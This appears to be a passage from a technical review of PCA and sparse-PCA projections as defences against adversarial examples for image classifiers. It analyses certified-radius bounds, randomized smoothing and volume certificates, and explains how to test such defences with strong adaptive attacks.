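For a head with $u=(1,1)$, the bound on the ℓ1 norm falls from 4 for the dense $W_A$ to 3.4 for the sparse $W_B$. But the norm itself rises from 2 to 2.4, because the two rows of $W_A$ cancel each other in the last two features. At equal margins, the sparser projection therefore has a smaller ℓ∞ radius.

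The argument also treats $u$ as fixed, although each projection gets its own trained head. Dividing $W$ by ten and multiplying $u$ by ten makes the columns of $W$ ten times smaller without making the classifier more robust. Every score, prediction and radius stays the same, because the scores depend on $W$ and $u$ only through the product $W^\top u$.

#### The ℓ2 bound

Under an ℓ2 budget, the argument gives sparse PCA no advantage. Steunou and colleagues define both methods with rows of length 1. The spectral norm of such a matrix is at least 1, since a head that uses a single component gives $\|W^\top u\|_2 = \|u\|_2$. PCA has orthonormal rows and attains exactly 1, so no sparse projection can have a lower bound, and the bound can be higher if the sparse components overlap. Particular heads may still do better with overlapping rows, because a head that subtracts one row from the other benefits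 from the overlap, but the inequality is not enough to tell when this happens.

#### The ℓ∞ bound

The ℓ∞ bound depends on the sum of the column lengths, $\sum_i\|w_i\|_2$. Vu and Lei (2012, *Minimax sparse principal subspace estimation in high dimensions*) show that for $r$ orthonormal components this sum lies between $r$ and $\sqrt{rD}$ and is the same for every orthonormal basis of a given subspace. The bound therefore doesn't change when dense components are replaced with sparse ones that span the same subspace. They also distinguish subspaces that involve few variables overall from subspaces that merely have a basis of sparse vectors. The bound is smaller for the first kind, but sparse PCA aims only for the second.

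With 100 components on MNIST, the sum lies between 100 and 280. If each component uses 39 pixels, the components together have 3,900 non-zero entries, enough to cover every pixel about five times. If these entries are spread evenly across the pixels, the sum reaches the maximum of 280, even though each component is 95% zeros. If all the components used the same 200 pixels, the sum could not exceed 141.

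If the head's weights, the entries of $u$, are independent and normally distributed, the average of $\|W^\top u\|_1$ is proportional to this sum, so halving the sum halves the average norm. For a trained head, the inequality gives little information about the norm. If the components are orthonormal, whether sparse or not, $W^\top u$ has the same Euclidean length as $u$. The ℓ1 norm of a vector with 784 entries is at most 28 times its Euclidean length, so $\|W^\top u\|_1 \le 28\|u\|_2$. With 100 components, the bound of Steunou and colleagues is at least $100\|u\|_2$, so it is always looser than this one, which ignores sparsity.

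A better argument for sparse components considers them one at a time. An ℓ∞ change of size $\varepsilon$ moves projected feature $j$ by at most $\varepsilon\|W_j\|_1$, where $W_j$ is row $j$, and therefore

$$\|W^\top u\|_1 \le \sum_{j=1}^r|u_j|\,\|W_j\|_1.$$

Making each component sparse reduces this bound. Vävinggren and colleagues derive their sparse components from the same limit on each projected number. Marzi and colleagues note that their version of the bound is exact if the components share no pixels. But at most 20 components of 39 pixels fit into an MNIST image without overlapping, and Steunou and colleagues use 100 to 200.

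Even when the components don't overlap, the benefit depends on the head. If the head uses only one such component, with equal weights on its pixels, $\|W^\top u\|_1$ is 6.2 times $\|u\|_2$, far below the maximum of 28. If it uses all 20 equally, the final weights cover 780 pixels evenly and the ratio is 27.9. Sparse components reliably reduce the ℓ1 norm only when the head also concentrates on a few of them, which an ℓ1 penalty on $W^\top u$ would encourage directly.

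Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is "margin-conditional", meaning that sparsity enlarges the radius for a given margin but does not guarantee that the margin is preserved. They report that margins remained competitive in practice but give no figures. The margin caveat is correct but incomplete, since $W_A$ and $W_B$ show that the radius can shrink even at a fixed margin. For linear heads, one can compare the projections' robustness directly by training a head on each and plotting both certified-accuracy curves. Steunou and colleagues recommend this comparison, but their experiments use a non-linear head, to which the exact formula does not apply.

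## Computing a guarantee when the classifier is a neural network

The certified radius is exact for a linear head because a single weight vector determines how far any change moves the score. A neural network's slope varies with the input, so the linear formula for the radius no longer applies. One can instead bound the network's steepest slope, or add random noise to many copies of the input and certify the majority vote over their classifications.

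### Bounding the steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant $L_C$ of a head is the largest ratio between the distance separating two of its score vectors and the distance separating the projected inputs that produced them. Steunou and colleagues multiply it by the operator norm of $W$. A change $\delta$ moves the projected input by at most $\|W\|_{p\to2}\|\delta\|_p$, where $p$ is 2 or ∞ depending on the attacker's budget. The score vector therefore moves by at most

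$$L_C\,\|W\|_{p\to2}\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

When the score vector moves by a distance $s$, the margin between two classes shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,s$. If $m(x)$ is the margin over the runner-up, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

$$\varepsilon(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L_C\,\|W\|_{p\to2}}.$$

This bound is valid but usually far too small. $L_C$ is the steepest slope anywhere, including regions that contain no data. The product also assumes that the head responds most to the changes that $W$ passes on most strongly, which need not be true. The exact value of $L_C$ is impractical to compute for most networks, so people usually replace it with the product of the layers' spectral norms, which can be much larger. For example, suppose the first layer computes $a=\max(10x_1,0)$ and $b=\max(0.1x_2,0)$, and the second returns $0.1a+10b$. Each layer has a spectral norm of about 10, so the product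 is about 100. But the network computes $\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, whose slope never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$.

Steunou and colleagues argue that a sparser $W$ has a smaller operator norm and therefore makes the whole classifier less sensitive. This holds only if $L_C$ stays the same, and training may raise it. In the earlier example of evenly weighted components, the one with 39 pixels passes on 4.5 times less of an ℓ∞ change than the one with all 784. But if all the pixels brighten and darken together, the projected data also vary 4.5 times less along the sparse component. The head must then be 4.5 times as steep to produce the same scores, so the product of $L_C$ and the operator norm does not change. Ordinary training can produce this steeper head because it rewards large margins and does not limit the slope.

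Steunou and colleagues say that the bound predicts "exactly what we observe empirically" with a small network. The evidence for this is thin. The linear theory is compatible with the network results but doesn't explain them. As with linear heads, a smaller upper bound on sensitivity doesn't imply lower sensitivity, and the paper doesn't report $L_C$, the operator norms or the margins of the trained networks. The head has only two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, so the spectral norms would have been easy to compute. The paper also reports an advantage for sparse PCA under ℓ2 budgets, where the bound cannot favour it because PCA already has the lowest possible spectral norm, so the advantage there must come from the margins or the heads.

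### How much the ∞→2 norm can explain

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant operator norm is

$$\|W\|_{\infty\to2} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le1}\|W\delta\|_2 = \max_{\|u\|_2=1}\|W^\top u\|_1.$$

The first expression is the length of the largest change an attacker can make to the projected input by moving each pixel by at most 1. The second follows from duality and is the largest value of the dual norm $\|W^\top u\|_1$ over linear heads $u$ of length 1.

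For an orthogonal projection of rank $r$, this norm lies between $\sqrt r$ and $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of input features (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*). The upper limit holds because a change of at most 1 per pixel has a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt D$, and an orthogonal projection never lengthens it. The lower limit comes from moving each pixel by +1 or −1 according to a coin toss. The average of $\|W\delta\|_2^2$ is then the sum of the squared entries of $W$, which is $r$ when each of its $r$ rows has length 1, and at least one pattern of signs must reach this average. This argument does not need orthogonal rows, so the lower limit also holds for sparse PCA.

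These limits cap the benefit of replacing PCA with a sparse projection of the same rank. If the margins and the head's Lipschitz constant stay the same, the certified radius can grow by a factor of at most

$$\frac{\sqrt D}{\sqrt r} = \sqrt{\frac Dr}.$$

With 784 pixels, the cap is 2.8 for 100 components and 2.0 for 200. If a sparse classifier withstands an ℓ∞ budget five times that of its PCA counterpart, the operator norm can account for only part of the difference.

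The actual gain may be close to zero. When components share no pixels and each has equal weights on the pixels it uses, the norm is the square root of the number of pixels covered. The earlier example of 20 sparse, non-overlapping components therefore has almost the maximum norm. To lower the norm substantially, a projection has to give many pixels zero weight or weight a few much more heavily than the rest.

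### Adding noise inside the kept subspace

Randomized smoothing avoids the Lipschitz constant altogether, because its majority vote over noisy copies treats the network as a black box. The noise is usually Gaussian and spreads in all directions, but Awasthi and colleagues restrict it to the kept subspace. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run PCA on each colour channel separately and keep 200 of its 1,024 components. Let $P$ be the resulting orthogonal projection.
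2. Put $P$ in front of a network $f$ that accepts ordinary images, and train $f$ on projected images with added noise. The training also includes attacks on the smoothed classifier.
3. To classify an image $x$, compute $Px$, add many independent noise vectors that lie in the kept subspace and have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its directions, and count the votes.
4. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit $\underline p$ on the winning class's true share of the votes. If $\underline p$ exceeds one half, certify the ℓ2 radius

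$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p$. A share of 90% gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$, and 99% gives $2.33\sigma$. The formula covers the worst case, in which the network's boundary is flat and the attacker heads straight for it. The radius holds for changes to the original image, because projecting a change cannot lengthen it. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, and an attacker may still fool the network on a single noisy copy.

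Restricting the noise to the kept subspace allows a larger $\sigma$. Suppose an image has length $\sqrt D$. Noise in all directions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt D$, so $\sigma$ must be well below 1 or the noise overwhelms the image. Noise in the kept subspace has a typical length of only $\sigma\sqrt r$, while the projected image is almost as long as the original. One can therefore raise $\sigma$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{D/r}$ at the same ratio of noise to signal, and the certified radius grows in proportion. With 200 of 1,024 dimensions kept, the factor is 2.26.

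In practice, Awasthi and colleagues got their best results with half that factor, which makes the noise only 13% larger than in the method they compared against. The benefit is also smaller than the length argument implies, because a network that has learned to ignore the discarded directions is unaffected by noise in them. Awasthi and colleagues prove that projecting first and then adding noise in the subspace gives the same classifier as adding noise in every direction and then projecting. Their method is therefore standard smoothing applied to a network whose first layer is $P$, and it is open to the earlier objection that an ordinary network could learn such a layer by itself.

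Even so, the projection seems to help. Awasthi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks with a certified accuracy of at least 0.35 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. The best clean accuracy among these was about 0.65 with the projection and about 0.5 without it. At very small radii, the method without the projection did better because PCA discards some useful detail.

The choice of noise levels may explain part of this gap. The networks without a projection used a $\sigma$ of 0.12, 0.25 or 0.5. With the usual 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only $3.8\sigma$, which is 0.95 for $\sigma=0.25$, so only the networks with $\sigma=0.5$ could have reached a radius of 1.0. The comparison did not include a network without the projection at $\sigma=0.3$, which might have kept more of its clean accuracy than one with $\sigma=0.5$.

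### Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee

Awasthi and colleagues use the ∞→2 norm to turn a smoothing certificate into one for ℓ∞ budgets. To a projected classifier, a change $\delta$ is indistinguishable from $P\delta$, whose length is at most $\|P\|_{\infty\to2}\|\delta\|_\infty$. An ℓ2 radius of $R$ therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of at least

$$\frac{R}{\|P\|_{\infty\to2}}.$$

Without a projection, converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius requires dividing it by $\sqrt D$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.018, or less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

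Finding the exact norm is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A search for bad changes is no substitute, because it may miss the worst one, and dividing by a norm that is too small gives a false certificate. Awasthi and colleagues compute an upper bound instead. Take positive weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_D$ that add up to $D$, and find the smallest $\lambda$ for which

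$$x^\top P x \le \lambda\sum_{i=1}^D\alpha_i x_i^2 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

If every entry of $x$ is at most 1 in absolute value, the right-hand side is at most $\lambda D$. The left-hand side is the squared length of $Px$, so the norm is at most $\sqrt{\lambda D}$. Equal weights give $\lambda=1$ and the trivial bound $\sqrt D$. The algorithm improves on this by repeatedly finding the worst $x$ for the current weights and raising $\alpha_i$ wherever $x_i$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Each round takes one eigenvalue computation. The best bound of this kind is at most 1.25 times the true norm.

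The search for a projection with a small norm combines PCA with sparse PCA. It keeps the first few ordinary components, removes their contribution from the covariance matrix, and fills the remaining dimensions with sparse components. It computes the upper bound for different splits between the two kinds and picks the projection with the smallest bound among those that still reconstruct the images well enough. On CIFAR-10, with 200 dimensions per colour channel, the bound for the whole projection is 30.22, compared with $\sqrt{3072}=55.42$ for no projection. This increases the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius by a factor of 1.83. The largest possible factor when keeping 600 of 3,072 dimensions is 2.26.

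However, these figures are for budgets on discrete cosine transform coefficients, not on pixels. In the cosine basis, the kept subspace nearly coincides with a small set of low-frequency coordinates, which is the ideal case for this norm. In the pixel basis, the same subspace contains smooth images. If one of them is uniform grey, the norm is exactly $\sqrt D$, because an attacker can brighten every pixel equally and the projection removes none of the change. Overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ, so PCA will nearly always keep a direction close to uniform grey.

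Awasthi and colleagues argue that the cosine budget better measures what people notice. They show that a large change to one coefficient leaves a visible pattern on a CIFAR-10 image even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09. This is a reasonable argument for studying such budgets, but it does not support the claim that sparse PCA on pixels protects against ℓ∞ attacks on pixels.

### Measuring certified regions by volume

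Pfrommer and colleagues certify the same kind of classifier as Awasthi and colleagues but describe the safe region more completely. If the vote certifies a radius $R$ in the kept subspace, the prediction is the same for every $\delta$ with

$$\|W\delta\|_2\le R.$$

The discarded part of $\delta$ does not appear in this condition, so it can be any size. The region is a ball in the kept subspace, extended without limit along the discarded one. In three dimensions with one discarded, the region is an infinitely long cylinder.

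Since the region has no single radius, Pfrommer and colleagues compared volumes, counting only the part inside the box of valid images. On CIFAR-10, their method with 450 components had a clean accuracy of 85.8%, against 87.8% for standard smoothing. Its median certified volume was $10^{-3175}$, against $10^{-4377}$ for standard smoothing and $10^{-3881}$ for the best baseline, which fits an ellipsoid around each input. The gain over that baseline was 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN, whose images compress better. The setup favoured the baseline, because the researchers left out a correction that its certificates need to be valid.

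Such numbers are less impressive than they seem, because in 3,072 dimensions doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^{3072}$, or about 925 orders of magnitude. Balls with the three median volumes would have radii of 1.24, 0.50 and 0.73, so a gain of 706 orders of magnitude is equivalent to multiplying the radius by 1.7.

Even that overstates the method's benefit, because an attacker needs only the shortest way out of the region. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the certified radii in the kept subspace were very similar to those of standard smoothing. The whole gain in volume comes from the discarded directions, and an attacker who knows the projection has no reason to move along them. The new guarantee is therefore about as strong as standard smoothing's against a worst-case ℓ2 attack.

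The reported volume also hardly depends on the certified radius. It is a lower bound,

$$\frac{\pi^{r/2}}{\Gamma(r/2+1)}\,\rho^{\,r}\,(1-2\rho-2t)^{D-r},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball used in the calculation. Pixel values run from −½ to ½, and $t$ is the smallest ℓ∞ norm among all inputs with the same projection. The bound is largest at $\rho = r(1-2t)/(2D)$, and the procedure never uses a larger radius than this. With 450 components, the limit is at most 0.073. An image certified at radius 0.1 and one certified at radius 1 therefore get the same volume if they have the same $t$. At $t=0.4$, which Pfrommer and colleagues call typical, the formula gives $10^{-3160}$ for every certified radius above 0.015. This is close to the median they report, so the median mainly reflects the number of dimensions discarded.

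The extended region has some value against large changes that lie mostly in the discarded subspace. Pfrommer and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, then shrank the part of each change in the retained subspace to a set length. When they removed that part completely, attacks with a pixel budget of 32/255 lowered standard smoothing to 59% accuracy, while the projected classifier stayed at 79%. When they used a budget of 8/255 and allowed that part a length of up to 1.0, standard smoothing had 34% accuracy and the projected classifier had 35%.

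Other work on unevenly shaped noise shows the same gap between gains in volume and gains in radius. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports up to sixfold gains on MNIST by a volume-based measure, and attributes them to optimising the overall volume instead of the worst-case radius. When the method used one noise pattern for a whole dataset, certified accuracy at a given radius improved only modestly.

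### Smoothing two half-images

Smoothing can be done in fewer dimensions without discarding any. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, start from the known result that, for noise of a given total length, the largest possible ℓ2 radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt D$. They split each image into two half-images, taking one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block of pixels for the first and the other diagonal for the second. Each half looks like the full image at a lower resolution. Two networks classify noisy copies of the halves, and the method averages their vote shares.

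If the halves have certified radii $R_1$ and $R_2$, an attacker needs changes whose lengths add up to at least $R_1+R_2$ to overturn the average. The cheapest way is to divide the effort equally, and the whole change then has length

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

When the radii are equal, this is $\sqrt2$ times either of them. The gain holds against the worst-case attack, unlike a gain in volume. However, each network receives only half the pixels and may be less confident in its answer.

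In the tests, the benefit outweighed this drawback. For classifiers trained with Gaussian noise, splitting the image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy from 76.2% to 83.4%. When a separate model removed the noise before classification, certified accuracy at that radius rose from 57.8% to 67.9%. On ImageNet, the corresponding gains at radius 0.5 were 3.6 and 7.2 percentage points. Splitting the image thus enlarged the radius that matters to an attacker, whereas the PCA projection of Pfrommer and colleagues left it about the same.

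### Fitting the subspace to each input

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) fit a separate PCA to each input's 500 nearest neighbours in the training data. They then add noise along each principal component in proportion to the neighbours' spread along it. This noise changes a face's smile, skin tone or hair instead of adding grain to the picture. For smile detection in celebrity photographs, certified accuracy at $\sigma=1.0$ was 86%, compared with 45% for standard smoothing.

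This comparison does not show greater robustness to adversarial examples. Niazi and colleagues note that equal values of $\sigma$ do not mean changes of equal size, because their method scales the noise by the local spread. They also smoothed networks without retraining them on noise, which especially disadvantages the standard method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that the standard method's certified accuracy falls sharply without such training.

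The certified region is an ellipsoid inside the local subspace and has no thickness in any other direction. Because the network receives the full image, the guarantee does not cover a change that leaves the subspace even slightly. By contrast, the region described by Pfrommer and colleagues is unlimited in the discarded directions. Niazi and colleagues aim at natural variation and do not present the method as protection against an attacker.

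Fitting the noise to each input creates another problem, because an attacked image may have different neighbours, and a deployed system that looks them up again would then smooth it differently. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which is unrelated to the half-image method, proves that certificates with input-dependent noise are valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. Niazi and colleagues certify using the noise fitted to the original input, but a defender receives only the altered image. PCA fitted once to the training set avoids this problem, because every input gets the same projection and the same noise.

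### What a certificate costs

Smoothing requires running the network many times for each input. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies per image takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares.

The number of copies depends on the vote share and the required confidence, not on the dimension, so projecting the input does not reduce it. Each run takes less computation only if the head accepts the $r$ coordinates directly. Awasthi et al. and Pfrommer et al. both map the projected input back to a full image, so their networks need as much computation as before. The volume calculation of Pfrommer et al. adds about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, though checking whether a particular change is safe takes only one matrix multiplication.

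Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, avoid most of the sampling by accepting a weaker guarantee. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. The system then needs only a single noisy copy of each new input to decide whether to approve it. The threshold ensures that, on average over future inputs, the system approves a changed prediction at most 5% of the time, but it guarantees nothing about any particular input. The table compares this method with full smoothing and with a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, all on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14.

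| Method | Network runs per image | What the guarantee covers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | each input, with high confidence | 56.1% |
| Calibrated threshold | 51 | the average over inputs | 48.5% |
| Small Lipschitz constant | 1 | each input, with certainty | 41.2% |

The threshold method becomes much weaker at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy is 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for full smoothing, and at 0.75 the standard version certifies nothing. The third row comes from a different, larger network, so it is only a rough comparison.

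That row also shows that Lipschitz bounds can be useful when the network's design and training keep the constant small. Such a network could serve as the head of a PCA defence. Because PCA has a spectral norm of 1, the head's ℓ2 radius would carry over unchanged to the original input, and computing it would take one matrix multiplication and one run of the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines the two approaches in a smoothing radius that accounts for the network's Lipschitz constant.

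## Testing the defended classifier with strong attacks

Because certificates for neural networks are usually loose, most of the evidence about PCA as a defence comes from attacks, and a badly run attack can make a defence look far stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried attacks designed for their own defence. They did this by using existing techniques more carefully.

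### Attacking the projection and the head together

The tester first treats the projection and head as one function, $h(x) = C(Wx+b)$, and computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the original pixels. Bhagoji and colleagues did this by adding $W$ to the network as a fixed layer just after the input. This step is easy to get wrong when separate software performs the PCA, because automatic differentiation then stops at the $r$ projected values, and the tester may apply the perturbation budget to those values instead of the pixels.

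Mistakenly limiting changes to the projected numbers instead of the pixels hardly matters under an ℓ2 budget, because the rows of $W$ are orthonormal and any change to the projected numbers can be made by a pixel change of the same length. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it makes the attacker too weak. A limit of $\varepsilon$ on each projected number lets the projected point move at most $\varepsilon\sqrt r$, while the same limit on each pixel lets it move at least that far, and possibly as far as $\varepsilon\sqrt D$.

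Leaving the preprocessing out of the attack is worse. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest cosine-wave coefficients of each image, much like the sparsifying front ends described earlier. Its inventors reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels by any amount, but they computed their attacks on the classifier alone and then filtered the resulting images. When Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the filter as well, they had to change a median of only 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, compared with about 15 when there is no defence.

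Some preprocessing has no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a rounded number does not change when the input changes very slightly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, run the preprocessing normally to compute the scores, but compute the gradient as if the preprocessing returned its input unchanged. An attack on a PCA projection doesn't need this trick, because the projection's derivative is $W$.

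Testers can check the attack code by running it on a linear head behind the same projection. The linear head's exact certified radius is known, so a working attack should find adversarial changes barely longer than that radius. If it finds only much longer ones, its settings or code are at fault, and its results on a network head are unreliable.

### Steps, restarts and losses

An attack that stops too early makes a classifier look robust. For example, Tramèr and colleagues took an ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks with a reported accuracy of 48% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and improved the attack one change at a time.

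| Attack | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget | 48% |
| larger steps (three times the size) | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| adding a different kind of attack | 5% |
| repeating that attack a few times | 0% |

Ten steps of a tenth of the budget each are just enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget, so an attack that starts at a random point on the wrong side of the original cannot reach the opposite edge. The last two rows use a different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The ensemble's earlier evaluation also included several attacks, but most were close variants of projected gradient descent, and when one variant fails the others usually do too.

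An attack's loss function also affects how well it works. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the probability of the right class. The Carlini–Wagner loss uses the difference between class scores, which often works better when the classifier is very confident. Targeting each wrong class in turn also helps, because an untargeted attack may get stuck moving towards one class when it could have reached another.

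The tester should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a classifier gets every clean image right, and two attacks each fool it on 40% of them, with no image in common. Its robust accuracy is then at most 20%, although averaging the two results would give 60%. AutoAttack, a widely used package, runs several attacks that need little tuning, including Square Attack, and keeps the worst result for each image.

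Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate the testing of defences, because each defence needs an attack adapted to it. PCA needs less adaptation than most. The map is fixed, differentiable and deterministic, so an ordinary gradient attack on $h$ already accounts for the defence.

### Features that hide the gradient

A linear map cannot hide gradients, but the features it produces can make the head do so. The fully connected networks that Bhagoji and colleagues used for their main results have sigmoid units, which turn a weighted sum $z$ into

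$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

The sigmoid's true slope at $z=18$ is about $1.5\times10^{-8}$, but in 32-bit arithmetic $\sigma(18)$ rounds to exactly 1, so the formula $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ gives a slope of zero. If this happens in every unit of a layer, the whole gradient is zero and the attack never leaves its starting point. Features on the wrong scale make this more likely. Forgetting to divide pixel values by 255 makes every projected feature 255 times as large, and anti-whitening deliberately stretches some components relative to others.

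One of the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had this kind of fault. Its code applied a sigmoid to each network's output and then took logarithms, which was numerically unstable. The ensemble's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell below 20% when they removed the sigmoid and logarithm and used a loss on the raw scores. It fell below 5% when they then targeted each wrong class, with five random starts per class.

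To test a PCA defence, the tester can count how many test images have a gradient of exactly zero, recompute the gradients in 64-bit arithmetic, and use a loss based on the classifier's raw scores. If the hidden units saturate, the attack can replace the sigmoid with a function that saturates less when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues note that their substitution method also works on parts of a network that are already differentiable.

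### Attacks without gradients, and larger budgets

A white-box attacker can do everything that a query-only or transfer attacker can. If Square Attack, or examples computed on another model, fool the classifier on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues found this pattern in a defence that recodes each pixel as a row of zeros and ones. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but examples transferred from a different model had already reduced it to 67%. A better white-box attack reduced it to 30%.

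Random search over 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget can also show that a gradient attack is failing, by finding an adversarial example where the gradient attack found none.

For the transfer test, the substitute model should include its own projection, fitted to the attacker's data. The test also needs larger changes to the images than a white-box attack does, and a tester who transfers only the smallest changes that fool the substitute will overrate the defence. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained an undefended network on each half, and used changes computed on one network to attack the other. These attacks succeeded 98% of the time with changes of mean length 5.1, compared with 2.05 for direct attacks on an undefended network.

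The last check is to raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so any accuracy that remains at a very large budget comes from a failed attack. The ensemble with the unstable logarithms kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where every image can become the same uniform grey. The paper proposing the ensemble had cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the gradients were sound.

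These warning signs suggest that a defence hides its gradients, but some defences with hidden gradients show none of them. For this reason, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to the habit of treating the list drawn up by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list might not cover every case.

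### A linear classifier with 80 components

Bhagoji and colleagues first tested PCA with a linear support vector machine on MNIST. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, projecting the data onto 80 principal components cut the success rate of an exact white-box attack from 99% to 19.75%. An attacker who did not know about the projection succeeded only 2% of the time.

Doubling the budget to 1.0 raised the unaware attacker's success rate to only 3.4%. A white-box attack with almost the same budget, 0.95, caused errors on half the test images. With 40 components, a white-box attacker needed a budget of 1.75 instead of 0.3 to cause an error rate of 86.6%, and 2.5 instead of 0.5 to cause one of 98%.

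The unaware attacker does badly for two reasons. Let $w$ be the weight vector of the undefended classifier and $v = W^\top u$ that of the defended one, with two classes for simplicity. The attacker moves the input by $\varepsilon$ along $w$, which shifts the defended score by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{v^\top w}{\|w\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|v\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$. A white-box attacker moves along $v$ and gets the full $\varepsilon\|v\|_2$. Ignorance of the defence therefore has the same effect as multiplying the budget by $\cos\theta$. This cosine is itself a product,

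$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|Pw\|_2}{\|w\|_2}\,\cos\varphi,$$

with $\varphi$ the angle between $v$ and $Pw$, the part of $w$ in the kept subspace. The first factor measures how much of the attack the projection deletes. The second measures how badly the remainder is aimed, because retraining has turned the head's weights in another direction. If each factor is one half, the unaware attacker needs four times the white-box budget.

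An unaware attacker with a budget of 1.0 did less damage than a white-box attacker with a budget of 0.5, which suggests a cosine below one half. This estimate is rough because MNIST has ten classes and the angle differs between pairs of classes.

Most of the fall from 99% to 2% would remain if the attacker knew about the defence, since the white-box rate is still only about 20%. That isn't true of every linear filter. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. The blur undid 80% of the adversarial examples computed without it, and an unaware attacker needed changes three times as long to succeed. When they treated the blur as one more layer and attacked the whole model, the mean length of the successful changes did not increase. Testing only against an unaware attacker would have made the blur look like a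 strong defence.

### Fully connected networks

The gains were smaller for neural networks. Bhagoji and colleagues kept 40 components and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. All the attacks in the table are white-box. The last two columns show the factor by which the attacker's budget had to grow to cause a given error rate.

| Attack | Success without PCA | Success with PCA | Factor, 60% errors | Factor, 90% errors |
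|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 41.42% | 16.7% | 1.5 | not given |
| Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | 41.64% | 10.14% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 65% | 29.5% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The Carlini–Wagner row deserves the most weight because the other two attacks take a single step. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 63.8% of images with PCA, compared with 90% without it. PCA also raised the ℓ∞ budget needed for a 90% error rate from 0.11 to 0.23. This looks encouraging, since Bhagoji and colleagues describe changes of 0.15 per pixel as just visible and changes above 0.2 as very obvious. But projected gradient descent, which they did not run, would probably need a budget below 0.23.

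A classifier that is equally sensitive in all directions provides a baseline for these factors. As the earlier check on attack directions showed, a projection would lengthen the attacks on it by a factor of about $\sqrt{D/r}$, which is 3.1 for 80 components and 4.4 for 40. The support vector machine beat this baseline, with the budget for 50% errors rising 5.9 times, while the network fell far below it. The comparison is loose because both heads were retrained and the baseline assumes a fixed one, but it fits the idea that the linear classifier had relied heavily on low-variance directions and the network had not.

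PCA helped more against transfer attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues computed single-step adversarial examples on the undefended two-layer network and used them to attack a network with three layers of 200 units. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, PCA cut the attack's success rate from 51.2% to 13.2%. The attacker knew neither the architecture nor the defence, so part of this reduction has the same cause as the unaware attacker's failure against the linear classifier.

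### The comparison with a convolutional network

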